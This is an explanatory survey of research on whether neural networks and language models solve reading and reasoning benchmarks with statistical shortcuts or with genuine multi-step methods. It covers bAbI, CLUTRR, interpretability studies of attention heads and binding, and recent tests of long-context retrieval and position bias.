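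The table follows one passage from the two-fact task, which Lee, He and colleagues (2015) reprint in *Reasoning in Vector Space*. The last column is not part of the passage.

| Line | Statement | Where the football is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary went to the kitchen. | unknown |
| 2 | Sandra journeyed to the office. | unknown |
| 3 | Mary got the football there. | kitchen |
| 4 | Mary travelled to the garden. | garden |
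| 5 | John travelled to the office. | garden |
| 6 | Sandra moved to the garden. | garden |
| 7 | Mary dropped the football. | garden |
| 8 | Mary journeyed to the kitchen. | garden |

The question "Where is the football?" comes after lines 4, 6 and 8, and the answer is always the garden. After line 4, a reader has to combine two facts: Mary has the football, and Mary is in the garden. After line 8, the reader also has to notice that Mary left without it. Two simpler rules get some of these questions right:

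| Question comes after | Place nearest to the latest "football" | Last place mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Line 4 | office (wrong) | garden |
| Line 6 | office (wrong) | garden |
| Line 8 | garden | kitchen (wrong) |

The proximity heuristic picks the office at first because "office" is four words before "football" and "garden" is six words after it. After line 8 it picks the right place, but only because Sandra had just walked into the same garden.

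With 1,000 training questions per task, an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) correctly answered 20% of the questions that required two facts, little better than guessing among six places. A memory network got 100%. It was designed to follow a two-step chain, first picking the statement that best matches the question, then the one that best matches the question and the first statement together. Its training data also marked which statements were needed. The best version of the memory network averaged 93% over the 20 tasks.

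*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) describes the first network to reach Weston and colleagues' pass mark of 95% on all 20 tasks. With 10,000 training questions per task, its average error was 0.5%. The network has several memory slots that it can update after every sentence, so one slot could hold the football's current location. In a separate test, it tracked two agents moving on a grid. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, it made no errors on sequences of 40 steps and was wrong 8% of the time on sequences of 80. A rule based only on surface patterns in short sequences would probably have done worse on the longer ones.

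### What the bAbI scores rest on

Lee and colleagues showed that the first three bAbI tasks, which need one, two or three facts, depend on a single relation: one thing belongs to another. They represented each person, object and place as a vector of length 1, and the statement "x belongs to y" as the product xyᵀ. If f is the football, m is Mary and g is the garden, then

(fmᵀ)(mgᵀ) = f(mᵀm)gᵀ = fgᵀ,

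because mᵀm = 1. Multiplying "the football belongs to Mary" by "Mary belongs to the garden" gives "the football belongs to the garden". With rules of this kind, written by hand, Lee and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on all 20 tasks. Weston and colleagues considered hand-written solutions beside the point, since they wanted to test whether a system can learn to solve the tasks. But the analysis does show that there is less variety to learn than the number of tasks suggests.

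Kaushik and Lipton also ran their partial-input tests on bAbI. On the two-fact task, a memory network scored 100% with the full input and 86% when each passage came with a random question. The 86% is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because a model can sometimes tell what to look for without the question. In the passage above, the football is the only object, but the model still has to work out where it is. The task about sizes gives stronger evidence of a shortcut, since the network scored 93% with the full input and 91% with the question alone. It could do this if, for example, boxes fit into suitcases in every story.

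Another way to test what a high score means is to combine skills the network learned separately. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) trained models on the original tasks and tested them on new combinations. For example, one original task requires tracking objects and another requires working out who "he" refers to, but none requires both. The table gives accuracy for seven of the tasks.

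| Test questions | Henaff and colleagues' network | BiDAF | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 96.8% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| New combinations | 22.2% | 30.5% | 57.7% | 62.7% |

Scores on the original tasks did not show a large difference between the models. RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained on general text, did about twice as well on the new combinations as the other two models. The network designed to track the state of a world did worst.

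Tamari and colleagues then changed T5's training data:

| Training data | Questions | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 63,000 | 62.7% |
| Original passages with extra questions | 190,158 | 71.6% |
| New, more varied passages | 17,000 | 95.8% |

The varied passages still left out some of the combinations in the test, but they had a more even mix of questions that need few facts and questions that need many. Variety helped much more than quantity, so T5's low score was largely due to the original tasks. But on a harder mixture of 12 tasks, T5 reached only 84.8% with varied training. It often answered "Where is Mary?" questions correctly but got the equivalent yes/no questions wrong, which would not happen if it worked out a location once and used it to answer both.

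### Family relations in longer chains

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tests whether models can apply familiar rules to longer chains. In one story, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. The model has to name the relationship between Brett and Jim, which it can do by inferring that Brett is also Boyd's father and therefore Jim's grandfather. A program generates the facts and builds longer stories by joining passages that people wrote, each covering one to three facts.

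The researchers trained models on chains of two and three facts, with 5,000 stories for each length, and tested them on chains of up to ten. Every model did worse as the chains got longer. Adding chains of four to the training data helped all of them.

*Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes this result as a failure to learn to reason systematically. Sinha and colleagues' controls suggest that the models also had trouble understanding the text. Some of the human wordings were kept out of training and used only in the test, so the test contained unfamiliar sentences as well as unfamiliar chains. When the same wordings appeared in training and testing, the text models did about as well as a graph network, which receives the facts directly instead of the story. But the graph network also got worse on longer chains, so trouble understanding the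 text cannot explain the whole decline.

Most of the text models did better when the stories included extra facts about the same people that were not needed to answer the question. One LSTM's accuracy rose from 58% to 76%. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the added sentences unintentionally revealed people's genders, which narrows down the possible relationships. The graph network's accuracy, however, fell from 100% to 24% when the extra facts created a second route between the two people. After training on such stories, it scored 98%. Even a network that receives the facts in perfect form can learn a method that works only for the family structures it was trained on.

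When Sinha and colleagues also tested people, workers with limited time got more than 70% right on chains of up to three facts and 40–50% on longer ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right. Lower accuracy on long chains therefore does not by itself show that a reader lacks the method.

### Two samples of the same logic problems

A network may fail on CLUTRR because it cannot represent the solution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ruled out this explanation for their task. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart, then evil". The model must decide whether a further statement, such as "Alice is evil", follows. The adjectives' meanings don't affect the answer, and the longest problems need six steps.

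The researchers proved that a BERT with n layers can solve any such problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. The proof gives the weights explicitly. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies every rule whose conditions are already met. They programmed these weights into a 12-layer BERT, which solved every problem of up to ten steps.

They next trained ordinary copies of BERT on two large samples of the same kind of problem. In the "rules first" sample, a program drew random facts and rules and computed the answer. In the "answers first" sample, it set which statements were true and then drew facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem of this kind, so a network that had learned the correct procedure would do equally well on both.

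| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both samples together did not solve the problem. The network scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture but 55.2% after a slight change to the "answers first" program.

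The original network relied partly on the number of rules in a problem. The more rules there are, the more likely a given statement is to follow from them. Among "rules first" problems with exactly 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for each number of rules up to 80, a network trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on six-step problems from the other sample, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

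The link between rules and answers follows from logic, because adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. It does not come from a careless choice in building the dataset. Other clues work the same way, and they are stronger in combination. The answer was "true" in 90.8% of problems with 15 facts, and in 99.1% of those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length. The program would have to generate at least 55 times as many problems to balance the answers for that combination alone.

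Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the table supports a more limited conclusion for short chains. The network trained on "rules first" problems solved 99.3% of the two-step problems in the other sample, which it could hardly have done by counting rules. It may have learned to apply rules for a few steps and used statistical clues for the rest.

### Exact shortcuts

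*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean a way of getting the result of many sequential steps in fewer rounds. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, processes a text in a fixed number of layers, so a six-layer transformer cannot carry out 100 steps one after another in a single pass. It can sometimes get the same result by doing several steps at once.

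Suppose the key is in the box, the box is in the drawer, the drawer is in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen. A reader who follows the chain one link at a time needs three joins in a row. A network could join the first two facts (the key is in the drawer) and the last two (the drawer is in the kitchen) at the same time, then join the results. That takes two rounds instead of three. Each round halves the number of facts left to join, so 1,024 facts take ten rounds.

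An automaton is a simple machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state according to each symbol it reads. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any automaton using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Some automata need even fewer layers. For example, one can tell whether a light is on after many presses of a switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd or even.

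Unlike the proximity heuristic, such a computation can be correct for every input up to a certain length. It may still fail on longer inputs, because the network has too few layers or never learned to count that far. A drop in accuracy on longer chains, as in CLUTRR, could therefore mean that the network relies on a statistical clue, or that it uses a correct method that works only up to a certain length. Behaviour on long chains is often not enough to tell which, so it helps to look inside the network.

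### Matching a word and copying its neighbour

Transformers move information between words through attention. An attention head computes a query for the current word and compares it with a key for each word it can attend to. It then copies information mainly from the words whose keys best match the query.

Two heads in successive layers can combine to form an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains the words "red lamp" and later "red" again, an induction head predicts "lamp". It works in two steps:

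1. A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the next position. The position of "lamp" then also records that the previous word was "red".
2. At the second "red", a head in a later layer looks for a position that records "red" as the previous word. It finds "lamp" and copies it.

The method does not depend on the particular words, so it also works for combinations that never occurred in training.

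Operations much like those of an induction head would be enough for a simple proximity rule. The network has to match a question word with the same word in the passage and then give extra weight to nearby words of the right type. To follow a chain of facts, it also has to use the result of one search as the query for the next, and each further search needs another layer unless the network can join facts in parallel. Because a proximity rule takes a transformer less computation, gradient descent may find it earlier. This is an inference from how attention works, and it does not show that BERT answers SQuAD questions with induction heads. Choosing the nearest candidate at any distance also takes more than copying the next word.

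### A network that learned to follow paths

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found that a small transformer did follow chains of links. They trained a six-layer network on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 numbered points. The input lists the tree's links in random order, then gives a goal and the point at the top of the tree. The network has to write out the path from the top to the goal. It got 99.7% of the paths right on 15,000 new trees.

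Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 12. The network finds the first step after 1 by working backwards from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the end of the link 9 → 12 also records "9". It also copies the goal, 12, to the last position in the input.
2. In the second layer, an attention head looks for the link that ends in 12 and copies its start, 9, to the last position.
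3. In the third layer, another head looks for the link that ends in 9 and copies 4.
4. The network now has the whole path and writes 4 as the next point.

The heads resemble induction heads, except that they follow a link from its end to its start. With six layers, the network can climb at most five links this way. For longer paths, it also traces partial paths backwards from other points in the tree and stores them at input positions it no longer needs. It then joins them where they overlap, much like joining facts about the key in parallel.

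When neither method reaches far enough, the network favours points directly below the current one that have links of their own, because a path that has to continue cannot pass through a dead end. This heuristic is a shortcut because it can pick the wrong branch.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's internal values. If the second layer finds the point one link above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees that share that point. They therefore replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant distance from the goal. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links. Replacing the stored partial paths with ones from other trees had almost no effect on paths of up to five links but a large effect on longer ones, as the account predicts.

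These results are good evidence against the view that networks learn only shortcuts. The training conditions discouraged shortcuts because the trees were random and the links shuffled, so a link's position in the list carried little information, and the network saw only a small fraction of all possible trees. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although in early checks the network seemed to use similar methods for other orders. They do not claim to have shown a general ability to reason.

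BERT's results on the logic problems could also be explained by a correct method for short paths and guessing on long ones. Nobody has shown that BERT works this way, but Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures alone cannot rule it out.

A network can also move from a heuristic to a structured method during training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable can refer to another, as in "a = 5, b = a". To find a variable's value, the network had to follow as many as four such references and ignore unrelated ones. At first it guessed numbers at random, then it favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the references. A test at the middle stage would have shown the network relying on a shortcut, although it later learned the intended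 solution.

### How language models connect names with attributes

Language models also have to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie in order to answer "Who loves pie?" Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it in nine language models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They found three ways in which the models retrieve an answer:

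- **By order:** the model finds out which pair in the list the question is about, such as the second, and takes the answer from that pair.
- **By word:** the model looks for whatever is bound to the word in the question.
- **By pointer:** the model has already located the answer in the text and follows a direct reference to it.

The pointer is useful because these models can look only at earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model has not yet read "tea" when it processes "Tim", so it cannot store "tea" with the name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to look back from "tea" to "Tim" and keep a reference to that name.

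All three methods give the same answer to an ordinary question, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. For example, the model reads these two lists, each with its own question:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1st pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2nd pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
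| 3rd pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4th pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Ordinary answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copy the vector at the last word of the second run, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the same place in the first run. If that vector contains "the second pair", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first list. If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". "Pie" could also mean that the model had already retrieved its answer before the vector was copied, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further experiment to confirm that the pointer exists.

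Earlier studies of two or three pairs had found that models retrieve by order. With 20 pairs, this held only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order explained about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from pairs close to the right one, which suggests that order located the answer only roughly. The models compensated by relying more on words and pointers. A formula combining all three methods matched the models' predicted probabilities for the next word with 95% agreement.

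Retrieval by order selects a pair by its place in the list, whereas the proximity heuristic selects a word by its distance from a question word. But their errors can look similar, because a model that tracks order imprecisely returns an item from a neighbouring pair. Someone who saw only those answers might conclude that the model had picked a nearby word without binding anything.

### How far the evidence reaches

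Interventions can distinguish methods that give the same answers on every ordinary input, but only if researchers have an idea of what to look for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to think of the three methods before they could design lists that distinguish them. Brinkmann and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so they changed the values as well.

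A large network may not solve a task the same way a small one does. Suppose a sentence begins "Anna and Tom were in the park, and Anna threw the ball to". The next word should be "Tom", although "Anna" is the nearer name. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes such sentences using several kinds of attention heads in sequence. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a much smaller network on a version of the task reduced to names and two markers. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the correct name's score and lowered the wrong one's.

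Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's method may be more complicated because GPT-2 had to learn many tasks at once. The small network's task was also much easier, with only six names and 60 possible inputs. All 60 appeared in training, so the network's perfect score does not show that it could handle new inputs.

The binding results apply more directly to large models because Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied existing language models instead of training small ones. They found the same mixture in three model families, and it remained when they put ordinary text between the pairs and made the input much longer. Each question required only one connection, so the experiments do not show how the models follow a chain such as key, box and kitchen.

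## Large language models on old and new tests

Researchers fine-tuned most of the networks in the earlier experiments. After general training on text, they trained the networks on thousands of questions from a benchmark, so the networks could learn its regularities. People usually skip this step with large language models and simply give the model an instruction and a question. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

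Both changes could weaken shortcuts. A model that has not been trained on SQuAD has had less chance to learn where the answers tend to be, and a model that writes out each step is less likely to skip one. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may already have learned the writing habits that make shortcuts work, such as putting a date beside the event it belongs to.

### Removing the nouns from sentence pairs

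In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models without fine-tuning them. Most of their tests use sentence pairs, and they mainly compare results on two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and ANLI. Both have three labels: implied, contradicted or neither. The people who wrote MNLI's second sentences left clues to the label, such as "not" and "never" in contradictions. ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, so they left fewer such clues.

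The researchers deleted every noun. For example, "The museum opened its new wing in May" and "The museum has never opened a new wing" would become "The opened its new in" and "The has never opened a new." A reader can't tell what opened, but "never" still suggests that the second sentence contradicts the first.

To compare models that start from different scores, the researchers computed the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

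R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

MNLI has three possible labels, so random guessing would score about 33.3%. OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training data, fell from 90.8% to 73.3% on MNLI. Its margin above chance shrank from 57.5 points to 40.0, or 70% of the original margin.

Damaged text also makes models favour a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Where a model reports a score for each label, the researchers correct for this by subtracting the label's average score over all items. The correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R from 22% to 49%, so the uncorrected figure misses more than half of what the model retained.

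| Model | Kept on MNLI (%) | Kept on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. The difference appears both in RoBERTa and in language models that were never fine-tuned for the task, so fine-tuning is not its only cause. Model size had little effect. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger kept almost the same share on MNLI as the smaller.

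Grok 4.7 was the only reasoning model, and the only one to keep nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning removes the effect, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, without the correction for favouring one label.

### Shortcuts or memory?

MNLI is an old dataset with many copies online, so a model might recognise an item even with its nouns removed and recall its label. If so, removing nouns should reduce accuracy less on items whose text was in the training data than on other items.

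Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for 13-word stretches of the test items in the public training text of OLMo 2, a predecessor of OLMo 3. They found the first sentence or passage for 72% of items in the first round of ANLI and 21% of items in MNLI. The models had probably seen more of the text behind ANLI, yet they did worse on it when the nouns were removed. The researchers also made 80 comparisons between the items they had found and the rest, covering four models, four sets of items (MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI) and five kinds of damage. Only seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and the average difference was −0.8 points. Two indirect measures of exposure showed no sign of a link either.

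These checks cannot rule out memorisation, because they mostly detect the source passages rather than the questions with their labels, and they would miss a reworded copy. The researchers therefore also made 368 new items that no model could have seen, using sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote second sentences for most of them. Of the items, 168 imitate MNLI's style, 148 avoid its best-known clues, and 52 pair older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Fourteen volunteers checked the labels.

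When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items without clues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the others (62% to 74%). Memory cannot explain either result, and the reversal shows that the advantage depends on the small words that carry the clues.

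Grok 4.7 behaved like the other models on the new items. It kept 50% on the MNLI-style items and 42% on the rest. Its different behaviour on the old datasets therefore does not mean that it cannot use the clues.

Most of the new items have a label from only one volunteer. The second sentences without clues are longer than those with clues, which could affect how much information remains when words are removed. The difference is small for some models, such as 53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

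All eight models correctly labelled between 93% and 98% of the items without clues when the nouns were left in place, so they could judge the sentence pairs without the familiar clues.

### Questions that models can answer from knowledge

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering benchmark that supplies passages of evidence. This task is closer to reading comprehension than the sentence pairs are. The researchers kept the questions intact and changed or removed the passages.

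The evaluation used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing gives 50%. Without the passage, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% without the first sentence.

A simple classifier trained only on the BioASQ questions got 64.5% of recent ones right, slightly less than the 64.9% it would have got by always choosing the more common answer. Its result gave no evidence of a useful clue in the wording. The researchers also found no sign that models had memorised the questions. The models most likely used biomedical knowledge to answer without a passage. A model trained on many medical texts does not need one to answer whether aspirin affects blood clotting.

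High scores on damaged text therefore have different causes in the two datasets. A question-answering test that leaves out the passage also needs a check for clues in the questions, because otherwise it is unclear whether the model used knowledge or a shortcut.

### Long texts without shared words

None of these experiments tests the proximity heuristic. A more relevant test removes the words shared by the question and the text, which the heuristic needs. Many long-text tests hide one relevant sentence, called a needle, in thousands of words of other material. If the question repeats words from the needle, a model can find it by matching those words. *NoLiMa* (2025) introduced a benchmark that links the question to the needle through general knowledge instead of shared words.

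In one needle, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. The needle and the question share no useful words, so answering requires knowing that Brandade contains fish and that vegans do not eat fish. An easier question about the same needle refers to fish-based meals instead, so it requires only the second fact.

The original study tested 12 models available by early 2025. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark for newer models, with texts of up to a million characters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave only an answer.

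| Model | Easier question, 10,000 characters | Easier question, 1 million | Harder question, 10,000 characters | Harder question, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 69 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 75 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 50 | 63 | 25 |

Each figure comes from only 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about six points. The rise for Gemini 3 Flash amounts to two answers, but the fall for GLM-5.2 is too large to dismiss as a difference of one or two answers. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, missed one harder question in the longest texts. The researchers ran two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, only on other tests, so the table does not show the best that models could do by late 2026.

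Length alone does not explain the errors. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues placed two facts independently at random among thousands of unrelated statements and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters. Because the distance between the facts varied, a model that could use the second fact only when it was near the first would have failed often. The test used only ten pairs of facts, and the surrounding statements did not resemble them. It therefore shows that these models can find and use distant facts, but not that they can reject a plausible wrong answer.

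Smaller models have much more trouble when the question and the text use different words. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on NoLiMa with texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 4.0% with 32,000. On another question-answering task in the same study, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%. The study's method, which changes how the network represents word positions depending on the question, raised the score of a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 56.5% on the shorter texts. The method adds no knowledge about food, so some of the errors came from failing to pick out the relevant sentence.

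### Correct answers with missing evidence

Banerjee and colleagues also asked models to list the lines that supported each answer. On 200 questions that combine facts from several news articles, GLM-5.2 answered 88.5% correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right supporting lines for only 30%. The researchers report that models often cited only one of two necessary facts.

This resembles the disconnected reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues found in HotpotQA, but a missing citation is weaker evidence because a model may use a fact without listing it. Deleting the uncited fact and asking the question again would show whether the answer depended on it.

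A different change to the text gives better evidence of whether models use the text or their memory. The researchers added a second statement to the NoLiMa texts that supplied the missing knowledge, then replaced it with one that contradicted ordinary knowledge. A model that ignored the statement and relied on memory should do much worse after the replacement. GLM-5.2's correct answers fell only from 79% to 72%, so it mostly followed the text. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28% to 8%, though it had done poorly even when the statement was true.

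### Where the answer stands

Ko and colleagues trained BERT on passages whose answers were always in the first sentence, which made it favour that sentence. Language models can also favour certain positions without such training. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking the same multiple-choice questions four times, with the correct option first, second, third and fourth. A model whose answers depend only on the content should score the same each time. The table shows the difference between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, in percentage points, on English questions without examples.

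| Model | Answers directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Thinking step by step reduced the difference for every model in the table except GPT-5.2, whose difference was already small. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points. Larger size helped less consistently, as Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B when answering directly. Li and colleagues describe models with a built-in reasoning mode as nearly immune. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 showed less bias than the ordinary version. DeepSeek-V4 already showed so little bias when told to think step by step that its reasoning mode could hardly reduce it further.

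The language of the questions still mattered. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions when told to think step by step. A model that looks unbiased in English can therefore still depend on position in another language.

The researchers also gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. Its position made little difference for these models. In English, scores at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions in each language, chance alone could produce gaps of about that size. Moving a whole document does not change how far the answer is from the question's words inside it, so the test does not measure reliance on the proximity heuristic.

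Developers publish few scores on tests of long texts. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) looked for published scores for four flagship models on seven such tests. It found none for MiMo-V2.5-Pro or Kimi-K2.6, only scores from a much smaller substitute model for GLM-5.1, and a single score from the base version for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the four had a score on BABILong, which hides bAbI stories in long texts.

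### Word overlap inside the network

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for word matching in the vectors that networks use to represent sentences. Each comparison used an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For "The doctor visited the lawyer", the paraphrase could be "The lawyer received a visit from the doctor" and the distractor "The lawyer visited the doctor."

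A network passes the test if it places the original and the paraphrase closer together than it places either of them to the distractor. In symbols, with a for the original, p for the paraphrase and x for the distractor:

distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, x), distance(p, x))

The researchers applied this test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and of two networks trained to compare meanings. Shared words caused errors in all of them to some degree, and the errors became less frequent in later layers but did not disappear. The two specialised networks almost always passed when the distractor changed a name, but did much worse when it changed a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

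Despite these results, the models might still answer questions about the sentences correctly. The test compresses each sentence into a single vector, while a model answering a question can use the separate vectors of all the sentence's words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' work on binding shows that models track connections between words in ways that a single average could hide.

The results matter more for search programs, which do rely on single vectors to find relevant text. Banerjee and colleagues ran such a program on the NoLiMa texts and measured how much text it had to return to always include the necessary evidence. For the harder questions, this was about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and more than 202,000 from a text of a million. A language model given only the top few results may therefore never receive the sentence it needs.

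### Recalling two facts without writing them down

A recall test provides no passage, so the model has to join two facts from its training to answer a question such as "In which city was the composer of *Fidelio* born?" The intended solution is to recall that Beethoven wrote *Fidelio* and was born in Bonn. But if many training texts mention both *Fidelio* and Bonn, the model can answer "Bonn" without identifying the composer. This resembles the proximity shortcut, except that the words are near each other in the training text instead of in a passage.

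*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) introduced SOCRATES, a dataset meant to exclude questions that models can answer through shortcuts. The researchers removed cases where the first name and the final answer occur together, along with other possible shortcuts. They then compared models that had to answer at once with models that could write out the intermediate step.

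The models of 2024 combined the two facts far more reliably when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they did not, their success rate was low overall and varied greatly with the type of fact. These results are too old to describe current models, but they show that a model can know both facts and be able to combine them, yet fail when it has to do so in a single pass. A test that requires an immediate answer can therefore underestimate a model's ability.

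Another test from 2024, GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but models of the time often subtracted the five. As in AddSent, the added words often prompted a familiar operation that the problem did not require. The result is evidence about the models of that year, not about reasoning models of 2026.

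### More reasoning and more false alarms

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models remember something important when nobody asks about it. In one conversation, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi. Many messages later, the user writes "I've arrived", and the model should mention the cello. In three of the benchmark's five categories, over 94% of the later messages share no content words with the earlier message the model needs to recall, so matching words rarely helps.

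The benchmark also includes conversations in which the danger has passed, for example because the user has already dealt with it, and the model should say nothing about it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from GPT-5.2 at three settings. In the middle column, the final message contains another request.

| Reasoning | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | No reminder needed |
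|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| Medium | 96.7 | 87.7 | 46.4 |
| High | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

Reasoning made the model much better at giving necessary reminders, especially when it also had another request to handle, but hardly changed how often it gave unnecessary ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may follow a rule of always reminding the user.

Following that rule would earn a high total score. Of the 1,265 test items, 976 require a reminder, so a program that always gave the right reminder and never checked whether the danger had passed would score 77%. GPT-5.2 scored 69% overall without reasoning and 83% with high reasoning. The model correctly stayed silent on some items, so it was not simply following the rule. An unnecessary reminder is a minor inconvenience for the user, and developers may prefer a cautious model. Still, the items that need no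 reminder reveal a weakness that would not show on the others, as anti-shortcut examples do in a reading test.

### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that larger models and step-by-step reasoning have largely removed the problem. If so, the strongest reasoning models should do about equally well whether or not a shortcut works. Recent models' low position bias in English, GPT-5's results on NoLiMa, and the high scores on new sentence pairs without clues support this interpretation. The false alarms in TriggerBench fit it less well, because more reasoning left them almost unchanged.

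The other reading is that models still use shortcuts wherever a test permits them. If so, the benefit of a clue should depend mainly on the dataset and appear even in strong models. The new sentence pairs fit this prediction, since all eight models, including the reasoning model, kept more of their performance when the familiar clues were present. But like other partial-input results, these show only that the models can use the clues, not that they do so when given complete sentences.

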